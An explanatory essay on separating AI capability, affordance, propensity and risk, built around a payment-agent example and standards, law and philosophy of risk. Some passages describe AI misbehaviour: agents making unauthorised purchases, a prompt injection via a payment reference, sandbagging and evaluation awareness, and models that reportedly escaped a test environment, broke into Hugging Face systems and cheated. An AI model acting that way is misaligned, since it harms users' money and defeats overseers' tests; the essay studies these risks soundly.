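# Distinguishing what AI systems can do from the risk of harm they pose

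## Capability, hazard, risk and harm

People who assess the safety of AI systems distinguish what a system can do from the harm it is likely to cause. An AI agent with a payment card illustrates the difference. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to act over several steps with limited human direction. A user might ask one to watch ticket prices and buy two seats once they fall below a set amount. Umoh reports in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* that Mastercard has already built a product called Agent Pay to handle such transactions.

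Suppose a household gives a payment card to an AI agent that has passed a test in which it filled a basket, entered the card details and completed the order. The household knows from the test that the agent can pay, but not how likely it is to pay for the wrong thing, how much money could be lost, or whether anyone would get it back.

The test established a capability, which is what an AI model or system can reliably do when given the task. If the test ran in a mock shop with a made-up card number, no failure could have cost anyone money. A hazard is a potential source of harm, whether or not harm is likely. Here, the hazard appears when the household connects a real card. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. With a prepaid card holding $20 and a rule that the user approves every order, the hazard is still there but the risk is very small. With a credit limit of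 $10,000 and no approval step, the risk is far larger, although the agent and its test score are the same. The low balance and the approval step are safeguards, which are measures that make harm less likely or less severe. Harm is actual damage to people, property, rights or society. The household could use the $10,000 card without approvals for months and suffer no harm, but it would be at risk the whole time.

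A small real case involves capability, hazard, risk and harm. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. According to Fowler's account in the NZ Herald, the agent needed logins for grocery delivery services, and those logins also gave it access to the credit cards saved there. Fowler walked away from the computer and a few minutes later got a phone alert about a purchase. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* gives the sum as $31.43. OpenAI had described a safeguard that required the user to confirm every purchase, and the company acknowledged that it had failed.

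The database's automatic classification files that loss under "lack of capability or robustness". Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), a personal-finance article, describes a much larger loss, in which a trading bot sent $250,000 when it should have sent a small tip. A more competent agent might have avoided both losses, so harm does not necessarily rise with ability.

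### The standard definitions

Engineers settled most of this vocabulary for machines and consumer goods long before AI agents came into use. The usual reference is ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which advises people who draft safety standards. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that ...".

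The probability in that last definition has three parts, and each has a counterpart in the card example:

- Exposure to the hazard: how often the agent runs with a live card, and how much money the card can reach.
- The occurrence of a hazardous event, such as an order that nobody wanted.
- The possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. A phone alert helps if the shop still allows the user to cancel.

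A test of whether the agent can complete a checkout gives partial information about the second of these and none about the other two.

ISO/IEC call a safeguard a "risk reduction measure". Designers should first change the design itself, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users, because experience shows that even well-made guards fail and people ignore instructions. For the card, a low balance is part of the design, a confirmation step is a guard, and a warning on the sign-up page is information. Operator's confirmation step was a guard that failed, and the saved cards behind it had no $20 ceiling. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and ISO/IEC assume that every product has some. They define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. They advise against the word "safe" where it adds nothing, preferring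 "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", for example, because the public tends to hear "safe" as a promise that no hazard exists.

EU lawmakers copied the definition of risk almost word for word into the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It is point (2) of the European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions. The article doesn't define harm. The closest thing is its list of what makes an incident "serious": death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The last item goes beyond Guide 51, which was written with injuries and damaged property in mind. Translation can also cause confusion, because the French word "risque" can mean either the risk or the hazard, according to a note in *risk* (2013), an entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary.

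The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards by whether harm has occurred. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. An AI hazard is one that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so Fowler's egg order was an incident, though a minor one. Near misses count as hazards, so the same malfunction would have been a hazard if Fowler had spotted the order in time and cancelled it.

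Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, cites sources at several banks who say that agents have been acting independently of user instructions. In the OECD's terms, each such action is a hazard if it could plausibly lead to a loss, and part of an incident once somebody has lost money.

The OECD's definition of a hazard is narrower than Guide 51's in one respect, because harm has to be plausible as well as possible. Perset and Aranda also warn that hazards are "not simply AI models in general" but include a system's design, its training and the setting in which people use it. Other authors use the term more loosely and call a dangerous capability a hazard in its own right. The OECD's wording is a better fit for an ordinary ability such as making payments, since that ability endangers nobody until the system has money to spend.

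### Risk as a set of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, give a more exact account than the vague word "combination". They illustrate the difference between hazard and risk with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it. The risk is great in a rowboat but small in the liner Queen Elizabeth, because the ship is a safeguard. They write this symbolically as risk equals hazard divided by safeguards, so adding safeguards can make the risk as small as one likes but never zero.

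To measure a risk, an analyst then answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? What are the consequences if it does? Each answer to the first question is a scenario *s*, with a probability *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here is such a set for the household's card over one month. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity at most one of the three events can happen.

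| Scenario | Probability | Loss | Probability of losing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders the groceries twice | 1 in 20 | $20 | 5.26% |
| The agent books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date | 1 in 400 | $400 | 0.26% |
| A fraudster tricks the agent into emptying the account | 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | 0.01% |

Probability times loss comes to $1 in every row, but few households would find the three equally worrying. This is why Kaplan and Garrick object to the common saying that risk is probability times consequence, and prefer "probability and consequence". The average loss of $3 a month is correct for the table as a whole, but it doesn't show that one of the rows, and only one, could ruin someone. The last column keeps that information by adding up the probabilities, starting with the worst scenario. A plot of these totals against the size of the loss is what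 Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve.

The table also makes the difference between hazard and risk precise. Without both probability columns, it lists things that could go wrong, each paired with the damage it would do. Kaplan and Garrick define hazard as this set of pairs. A capability test may help someone write the list, but the probabilities have to come from somewhere else.

Estimates of risk also depend on what the person making them knows. In the paper's example, a man whose enemies have put a rattlesnake in his mailbox sees no risk in reaching for the post. Fowler similarly had not considered that the grocery logins came with credit cards attached. Risk in this sense is relative to the observer, but two rational people with the same evidence should arrive at the same table.

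### Two opposite mistakes

A high test score does not measure danger. Suppose a new version of the agent completes 99 checkouts in 100, where the old one completed 80. The household's risk may well have fallen, since the agent will get fewer orders wrong. It may also have risen, because an agent that can complete any checkout is more useful to a fraudster who gains control of it. The score alone does not show whether the risk rose or fell. A test of raw ability also leaves out the safeguards around that ability. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports that ChatGPT asks for permission before making a purchase and that OpenAI has trained it to refuse bank transfers. Those measures lower the probability of a loss.

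Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the leading AI companies set thresholds for what their models can do but not for the resulting risk. They regard capability as only the source of risk, and note that an analysis based on it tends to miss how attackers behave, which targets they choose, and the precise path to harm. Benchmarks, the standard tests used to score models, also measure capability imperfectly.

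The scores can still help rule out some scenarios. If an agent cannot complete a checkout, a fraudster cannot use it to do so and empty someone's account, so a low score on a good test can rule that scenario out. A low score is less useful for ruling out scenarios in which the agent fails through incompetence.

The opposite mistake is to take an absence of recorded harm as proof of safety. A clean record is evidence, and Kaplan and Garrick show how to weigh it. To answer a critic who fears scenarios that nobody has thought of, they propose adding a row for "other" and estimating its probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in that row has happened yet.

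A record without losses is better evidence about frequent events than rare ones. Suppose the household has used its agent for two years without a loss. If the chance of a duplicate grocery order were 1 in 20 a month, the household would have only about a 29% chance of avoiding one for that long, so the estimate begins to look too high. If the chance of a fraud that empties the account were 1 in 10,000 a month, the household would have about a 99.8% chance of avoiding it for two years. If the monthly chance were ten times as high, at 1 in 1,000, that figure would still be about 97.6%. The household has therefore learnt something about small, frequent losses but almost nothing about the large, rare one. If it raises the card's limit or drops the approval step, even what it learnt about small losses may no longer apply.

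Records also miss some harms. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, explain that the OECD's incident monitor found its cases in news outlets, so a loss that no journalist covered would not appear. The database entry on Fowler's eggs rests on a single report, and the customer who lost the money was a newspaper columnist. A $31 mistake is unlikely to have been recorded otherwise. Murray and colleagues likewise find little data on harm that anyone can link directly to AI. They make an exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years does put an upper bound on the risk. That lack is informative largely because such an attack would be hard to overlook.

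### What depends on the distinction

Legal duties, release decisions and bans can depend on either capability or risk. In the EU, duties depend mostly on risk. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's four tiers: prohibited uses, tightly regulated high-risk uses, limited-risk uses with transparency duties, and a largely unregulated remainder. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, considers in *Risk levels* that the vast majority of applications, such as spam filters and product suggestions, present no particular risk. For the most advanced general-purpose models, however, the Act relies on capability. Its definition of "systemic risk" covers only risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown.

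Companies deciding whether to release a model rely more on capability than on risk, as their thresholds show. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the AI Act, California's SB 53 and developers' commitments at the Seoul AI summit all call for risk assessments but largely leave the method open. A developer can therefore answer a question about risk with capability tests, and a regulator has no agreed method for judging that answer.

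The choice would affect the household. A ban on agents that can make payments would cover an agent with a $20 prepaid card as well as one with a $10,000 credit line. A duty that applies above some level of risk would treat the two differently, but someone would first have to estimate the probabilities, and there may be little evidence for those estimates when the kind of agent is new. A penalty for harm done requires no forecast, but it comes only after the money is gone.

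## What a system can do, what it is allowed to do and what it tends to do

A ban on agents that "can" make payments would be ambiguous, because people use "can" for both skill and permission. It could refer to an agent that is good at checkouts but has no card, or to one that has a card but is bad at checkouts. Capability is the skill. An affordance is what a system's set-up and surroundings let it do, which depends on its tools, accounts, permissions and degree of human oversight. A propensity is what a system tends to do when nothing forces its behaviour, such as asking before it spends. Not everyone uses the words this way. A Singapore framework for AI agents, for example, uses "capability" for actions that someone has enabled a system to take, which is closer to affordance.

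### What it takes to have a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin point out that AI researchers routinely test for capabilities without having settled what a capability is. Roughly, they propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it when it "tried". They spend most of the paper explaining why the definition needs both "reliably" and "tried".

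Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Testing him on a single vase proves little, because he could guess correctly. A language model can also answer correctly by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random. It has a tiny chance of producing a perfect answer to any exam question, but nobody would say it has the ability to pass the exam.

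A failure doesn't prove inability either, because Kevin may do badly in a dark room. Similarly, adding a few worked examples to a model's prompt, or asking for step-by-step reasoning, often raises its score without changing the model. Cognitive scientists call this the difference between competence and performance.

Harding and Sharadin think it is too generous to say that a model has a capability if there is at least one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds, which they take to be roughly the view of most practitioners. Their objection is that a model can reliably succeed without having the capability. Kevin could get every vase right by having memorised them, or by picking out the shabby ones if the forgeries happened to be shabby. A model that has to output 57 whatever the question will be correct when someone asks for 23 + 34, but it hasn't done any addition. Among real models,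 BERT, an older language model, scored well on tests of logical inference largely through shortcuts, such as assuming that a conclusion follows if it shares enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts fail. GPT-4 turned out to have memorised most of a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

Their full definition therefore contains a conditional. A model is able to do a task if, in some set of background conditions, the following reliably holds: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, then the output succeeds at the task. "Trying" is their shorthand for the "if" part, and they don't mean that the model has a will. They propose a test for it with two parts:

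- A change to the input that matters to the task should change the output. If 23 becomes 24, the sum should change.
- A change that doesn't matter should leave the output alone. Writing "plus" in place of the symbol should make no difference.

Suppose the household asks its agent for the cheapest eggs, and the agent always takes the first product on the page. In a shop that lists eggs from cheapest to most expensive, the agent will be right every time. If the shop reverses the order, the agent will buy the most expensive box. The order doesn't affect which eggs are cheapest, so the agent fails the second part of the test. A tester who only used shops that list the cheapest first would wrongly conclude that the agent can find the cheapest eggs.

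To measure a capability, Harding and Sharadin would discard the outputs where the model did not try and count successes among the rest. Suppose a tester asks the agent to make 100 purchases. It declines 40 of them with the same stock refusal and gets 57 of the other 60 right, for a raw score of 57%. A refusal that stays the same whatever the product is not an attempt to buy anything, so the capability score is 57 out of 60, or 95%. The 40 refusals are evidence about propensity. This method can mislead if the model rarely tries, because a model that refused 97 requests and succeeded on the other three would score 100%. Harding and Sharadin advise caution in such cases.

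They set no figure for how reliable success must be, because the threshold depends on the ability. For a harmful ability, such as producing hate speech, they accept that a single success may be cause for concern. One reason is that attempts can be repeated. Suppose a trick gets the agent to empty the account once in every 200 attempts. A shopping agent that succeeded 0.5% of the time would be useless, but a fraudster who can make 1,000 independent attempts without losing anything has a 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, chance of succeeding at least once. A sensible threshold therefore depends on how many attempts someone can make and what they lose each time they fail.

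### Where the account runs into difficulty

Companies often put a filter around a model to catch harmful outputs. Harding and Sharadin argue that if the filter worked perfectly, the model would keep its general ability to produce those outputs, but the model and filter together would lack it. They call the model's ability "masked". Similarly, a person keeps the general ability to break vases even when a particular vase is wrapped in thick bubble wrap.

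Developers train a model further on people's ratings of its outputs (reinforcement learning from human feedback), partly to make it refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often the model tries to carry out such requests, and barely changes its chance of success when it does try. Their evidence is that a clever prompt or a little more training can often undo the effect. The case would be harder if the training worked so well that nothing could ever get the model to produce hate speech. Most people would conclude that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

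Harding and Sharadin aren't sure that this last statement is definitely true or false. They say one could fix this by requiring that the model have some real probability of taking an action that would lead to success, but the drawback is that capability then depends partly on propensity. In practice the problem rarely arises, because testers who fail to get a harmful output have only shown that their prompts didn't work.

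The test for trying also has limits. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input matters, which leaves little to vary in the second part of the test. A test of behaviour also can't distinguish two abilities that always produce the same behaviour, such as real understanding and a perfect imitation of it. This limit is serious for philosophers but matters less for estimating harm, because the same behaviour causes the same harm whichever ability produced it.

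### Three lists of risk sources

The same distinctions appear in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which developers of the most advanced models can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Its Appendix 1.3 sorts possible sources of large-scale risk into 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary that developers have to consider the other two categories as well as capabilities.

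The Code lists the ability to use tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance. Likewise, it classes the ability to evade human oversight as a capability and the level of oversight as an affordance. It also lists the ability to deceive people as a capability, but a tendency to use that ability harmfully as a propensity.

Some entries fit their lists less well. "Lack of performance reliability" is listed as a propensity, whereas Harding and Sharadin treat reliability as part of having a capability. An agent that gets one order in five wrong therefore has a propensity to err on the first account and a weaker capability on the second. The third list also includes the number of users, the balance between attackers and defenders, and the vulnerability of the surroundings, which have more to do with who is exposed to a hazard than with what a system's set-up allows. The lists are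 meant to help developers think of risks, so the overlap matters little unless somebody counts the same weakness twice.

### One model in three settings

Suppose a bank offers its customers the same model in three products. The first has no tools, the second can read the customer's account, and the third can also make payments.

| Setting | What the set-up allows | What a mistake can do directly |
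|---|---|---|
| No tools | Answering questions | Give bad advice, which the customer may or may not follow |
| Read-only access | Seeing balances and past payments | Misreport a balance, or show private details to whoever reads the answer |
| Power to pay | Moving money, up to any limit | Send money to the wrong person |

The model's capability is the same in every row. All three copies would get the same scores if a tester connected them to a mock bank with a full set of tools. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, each copy has the general ability to pay a bill, but only the third has that ability as deployed.

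Propensity is also the same in every row, but its consequences differ. Suppose the model tends to obey prompt injections, text that an outsider plants in material an AI agent reads so that the agent will follow the outsider's instructions. A stranger sends the customer one cent with a payment reference worded as an order to transfer $500. The copy without tools never sees the reference unless the customer pastes it in. The read-only copy sees it but cannot move money, so the worst it can do is mislead the customer. The third copy can move money, so it sends the $500.

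A bank would also check each of the three in a different way. It has to measure capability with tests on which the model really tries, and propensity by watching many runs in which nobody pushes the model either way. It can mostly read affordances from the settings, so they are the easiest of the three to check and change. People still get them wrong, as Fowler did by overlooking the saved credit cards.

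### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic sells one Claude model under two names. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the pair as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026) reports that Mythos lacks those safeguards altogether. But Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a detailed reading of Anthropic's own test report, describes Mythos's safeguards as more permissive than Fable's, which matches Anthropic's wording for the previous pair.

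An earlier release used such a safeguard. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from June, explains that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries to Fable on some topics. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of those requests were harmless. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, recounts that in July users saw worse performance from Fable 5 and were convinced the model itself had become dumber. Within a day, an outside benchmarking firm showed that the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, had not changed. A classifier, a program that sorts requests, was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

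The next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, came out in September. They had identical weights, but paddo found a 5.1-point gap between them in Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. In a footnote, Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although by paddo's account the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, its report on pre-release tests, acknowledges that the classifiers would go on blocking some benign uses.

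Fable and Mythos therefore share a capability but differ in affordances: what the classifier lets through and who may log in. Whether Fable is "as capable" as Mythos depends on what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin suggest that any part of the set-up that stays fixed in every test may count. For a member of the public, the classifier is fixed, so the product is less capable in some areas. Someone who stole the weights could use the model without the classifier and without applying for access.

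Fable and Mythos are equally capable, so capability cannot settle which poses more risk. Fable has far more potential users, and its risk depends largely on how often the classifier fails to stop those who mean harm. The risk from Mythos depends more on how well Anthropic vets its smaller group of users. For the September pair, Anthropic ran its main risk evaluations on Mythos, which makes sense because looser safeguards hide less of what the model can do. It also reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) for Fable 5.1. That is mildly reassuring, though Anthropic would report the same thing if such a jailbreak existed and nobody had found it.

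### Why tests miss capabilities

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if there are some conditions under which it would reliably succeed at the task. Reliable success under one set of conditions is therefore enough to establish the capability, as long as the success isn't a coincidence. Failure shows only that the tester hasn't found any conditions under which the model succeeds. More skilled and varied attempts make failure stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability, but they can't prove it.

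The simplest cause of a missed capability is a poor prompt. Small technical choices matter too. Harding and Sharadin cite an experiment in which changing how text is split into tokens significantly raised scores on a set of abstract puzzles. They also object to the common and seemingly fair practice of giving every model the same prompt, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. They would instead compare each model at its best.

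Tools can also limit a model's performance. An agent will fail a checkout test if its browser cannot scroll down to the "pay" button, and the score alone won't be enough to tell why. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 about teams that used the model in a research exercise. The teams had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular product features and tool use, and not necessarily to the model's ability.

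Sometimes a test is too easy to show the limits of what a model can do. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. METR concluded that these tasks could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities and that it would need harder ones. It still judged the model to be roughly in line with the existing trend, based partly on background information, some of it from Anthropic.

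A model may also do worse in a test than it could, most commonly because it refuses the task. Developers can reduce refusals by testing a version with less safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test in which a "helpful-only" variant had to plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. In a separate test of malicious requests made to the model as an agent, Opus 5.5 refused less often than any other model in the comparison. A single score for "harmful tasks completed" would have combined the first result, which measures capability, with the second, which measures propensity.

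The less common form is sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and holds back. Recent models often recognise tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being in a test appeared to shape a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from a behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how behaviour changed, or by how much. The 43% figure therefore doesn't show that Mythos hid any ability, though it does show that behaviour in a test may be an unreliable guide to behaviour elsewhere. This is a bigger problem for measuring propensity than for measuring capability.

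The Code of Practice deals with all of these problems under "elicitation", the work of drawing out what a model can do. It says testers should be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model, and should give the model the tools it is likely to have when people use it. They should also consider fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. Harding and Sharadin explain that if a model succeeds after a little extra training, it probably had the ability already, and that the amount of training needed indicates how hard the ability is to bring out.

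### Abilities gained after training

Even a perfect test can go out of date while the model's weights stay the same. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call the cause "non-model gains", meaning improvements that come from neither a model's initial training nor the standard refinement that follows it. *Position*, their paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three kinds.

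Inference gain comes from using more computing power each time the model answers. The simplest method is to ask several times and take the majority answer. If an agent picks the right product 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the right product will win a majority of five runs about 94% of the time. Real errors tend to repeat, so the true gain would be smaller. More elaborate methods can close large gaps between models. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that raised Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, to the level of larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

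Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, chains of prompts, teams of agents or fine-tuning for a narrow job. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser, a debugger and other tools. It became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system for misuse around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Goemans and colleagues think most systems add nothing significant to what the best models can already do. But the few that do are hard to predict, and once someone publishes the method, anyone can copy it.

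Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers never had, such as classified data, specialised hardware or a government's expertise. A bank's private transaction records might be a commercial equivalent. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data sets gave the same improvement in performance as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. They also admit that this kind of gain is very hard to estimate, because outsiders cannot test a model with assets they aren't allowed to see.

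These gains make it harder to separate capability from affordance. A debugger is an affordance of the model, but the model and debugger together can reliably find flaws that the model alone would miss, so the system has gained a capability. Harding and Sharadin would treat a simple tool as part of the conditions, so the debugger would reveal an ability the model already had. They would count a complex enough arrangement as a new model. Recording what was connected during the test matters more than which description is used.

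An assessment made once, before release, therefore applies to particular weights with particular tools and a particular budget. In its summary of Mythos 5.2, for example, METR (2026) dates its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release, and bases them on an early snapshot and some information from Anthropic. It refers readers to a later assessment that drew on much more internal evidence. Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of what the model is capable of. Testers can get close to an answer, but it changes whenever computing power gets cheaper or a better method appears. The Code of Practice accordingly treats further training, new tools and extra computing power at the time of use as possible reasons to revise a model's risk report.

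Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the underlying model still sets the limit. Big Sleep and many other striking examples did use models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that non-model gains let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level stays the same. The Qwen result supports this narrower point, because a small model caught up with larger ones but did not overtake the best. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which stands to benefit if some responsibility moves from developers to the companies that build on their models. But the paper proposes checks on those companies in addition to tests of the model, and the payment agent shows why both are needed. The developer can test how well its model handles a checkout but doesn't know that the bank added a transfer tool last week.

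## When a possibility of harm is realistic

Even if a developer and a bank pooled everything they knew about a payment agent, they could imagine far more harms than they could guard against. A fraudster might trick the agent into emptying an account. The agent might somehow set off a run on the bank. Before paying for a safeguard, the bank will want to know which of these is a realistic possibility, meaning one with enough support to justify acting on it, and which is merely conceivable. People apply at least three standards here, often without saying which:

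- Bare possibility: nothing anyone knows rules the harm out.
- Credible pathway: someone can describe every step from the hazard to the harm, and each step is credible.
- Probability threshold: the harm is more likely than some set level, such as 1 in 1,000 a year.

The run on the bank is only a bare possibility, because nobody can say how an agent with a $20 card would cause one.

A harm can have a credible pathway and still be very unlikely. Suppose a fraud takes ten steps, and each has an even chance of succeeding if the previous one succeeds. No single step is far-fetched, but the fraud has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding, just under the threshold of 1 in 1,000.

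A possibility of harm can be realistic even when nobody can describe how the harm would happen. Suppose an agent has lost money on 30 of its last 1,000 orders and its developer cannot find the cause. A new customer faces roughly a 3% chance of a loss on each order. A developer who insisted on a full explanation before acting would be ignoring the record of losses, which is the best evidence available.

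A threshold also needs to specify the population and period it covers. If each customer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being defrauded in a given month, the risk may seem negligible to one household, but a bank with a million such customers should expect about 100 cases a month.

People who assess advanced AI models often have no data on how frequently a harm occurs, so they tend to look at the pathways that could lead to it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The guide's example of an incomplete pathway is propaganda. AI can produce it at scale, but political influence also requires an audience, which the model doesn't supply.

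Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step in a case for extinction needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could cause severe disruption doesn't show that it could cause extinction, because people live in many places and some could adapt. A case for extinction also has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail.

New evidence can move a scenario from conceivable to realistic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment. By OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Anyone who runs a similar test now has evidence that each of these steps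 can happen.

### Two bombs with equal odds

Some philosophers doubt that probability is the right measure of risk. On the probabilistic account, an event's risk rises with its probability given the available evidence. Professional analysts also count severity, but philosophers usually set it aside by comparing equally bad harms.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard uses two imaginary cases to argue against the probabilistic account. In both, a scientist has hidden a large bomb in a populated area, and nobody can find it in time. *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) retells the cases and disputes his argument.

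Bomb 1 will explode only if six specific numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery. There are 13,983,816 possible draws, so the odds against an explosion are about fourteen million to one.

Bomb 2 will explode only if three strange things all happen. The weakest horse in the Grand National must win by at least ten furlongs. Accrington Stanley, the worst football team left in the FA Cup, must beat Manchester United, the best, by at least ten goals. And the Queen of England must spontaneously speak a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard again sets the odds at fourteen million to one.

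On the probabilistic account the two bombs are equally risky, but Pritchard thinks Bomb 1 is clearly far riskier. Only a few coloured balls would have to fall differently for Bomb 1 to go off, whereas a great deal about the world would have to change for Bomb 2 to go off. Philosophers describe this difference using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. They order these worlds by how similar they are to the actual world. On Pritchard's "modal" account, the risk of a harm depends on the most similar world in which it happens. The more similar that world is to ours, the higher the risk.

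*In defence of the modal account of legal risk* (Pritchard, 2022) describes a lottery that everyone must enter and whose winner dies gruesomely. Each person's chance of dying is tiny, but Pritchard says everyone is at high risk because so little would have to change for any one of them to be drawn.

The account also gives a reason to add backup safeguards. If a nuclear plant has only one safety system, a disaster may be improbable but still close, since a single failure would cause it. A second system that starts when the first fails makes the disaster less likely and more remote. Similarly, if a household's only safeguard is approving each payment, one careless tap could empty its bank account. A low card limit would prevent this.

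### Objections to the modal account

Ebert and colleagues suspect that the intuition about the bombs has other sources. A lottery draw is easier to imagine than the Queen breaking into Polish, and people tend to judge easily imagined events as more likely. The stipulated odds for Bomb 2 also look wrong. A bookmaker gave the philosophers odds of 5,000 to 1 on Newport County beating Manchester City by at least ten goals. Three independent events with odds like that would have a joint probability of about 1 in 125 billion, making Bomb 2 almost 9,000 times less likely to explode than Bomb 1. Anyone who tacitly corrects the odds in this way will agree with Pritchard's ranking purely because they think Bomb 2 is less likely to explode.

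They also surveyed 105 people in the UK. The most common preference was to face Bomb 2, but a majority judged the two risks equal, and about one in three thought Bomb 1 riskier. The result weakens the claim that the difference is obvious, but it doesn't refute Pritchard, who could say that the argument doesn't depend on survey results.

Their main objection is that the modal account doesn't guide people who lack the relevant facts. Someone is about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia and wonders about the risk that it contains asbestos. If it does, the closest world with asbestos in the wall is the actual one, so on the modal account the risk is as high as it can be. The risk can be low only if the wall contains no asbestos, and the person doesn't know whether it does.

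Pritchard replies that actual risk differs from a reasonable assessment of it. People can judge how close a harm is from the information they have, and they can use the account to work out what to look for, such as a missing backup. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk*, a defence of the probabilistic account, quotes Smith's answer. If I can't reasonably judge that this wall is free of asbestos, I can't reasonably judge that it is free of asbestos in every similar world either. If I can judge that this wall is free of it, I have no reason to care about the other worlds. Smith's answer seems right for anyone who has to decide in advance. Under the account, a household would have to conclude that no fraud was going to happen before it could call the risk low.

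The same paper raises the problem that, under the modal account, the risk of a new technology such as AI radically changing the world is low by definition, because the changed world would be very unlike the present one. But cars, electricity and telephones did change the world radically, and the definition is not evidence that AI won't.

### The normalcy account

Ebert and colleagues offer an alternative that depends on how normal an event would be. An event is abnormal in their sense if it would call for a special explanation, as when a car fails to start, and not simply if it is infrequent. No lottery result needs a special explanation, because some set of numbers has to come up, but each of the triggers for Bomb 2 would. The risk of a harm then depends on the most normal world in which it happens. This account ranks the bombs as Pritchard does but avoids the asbestos problem. Because abnormal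 things sometimes happen, the risk of asbestos can be low even if the wall turns out to contain it.

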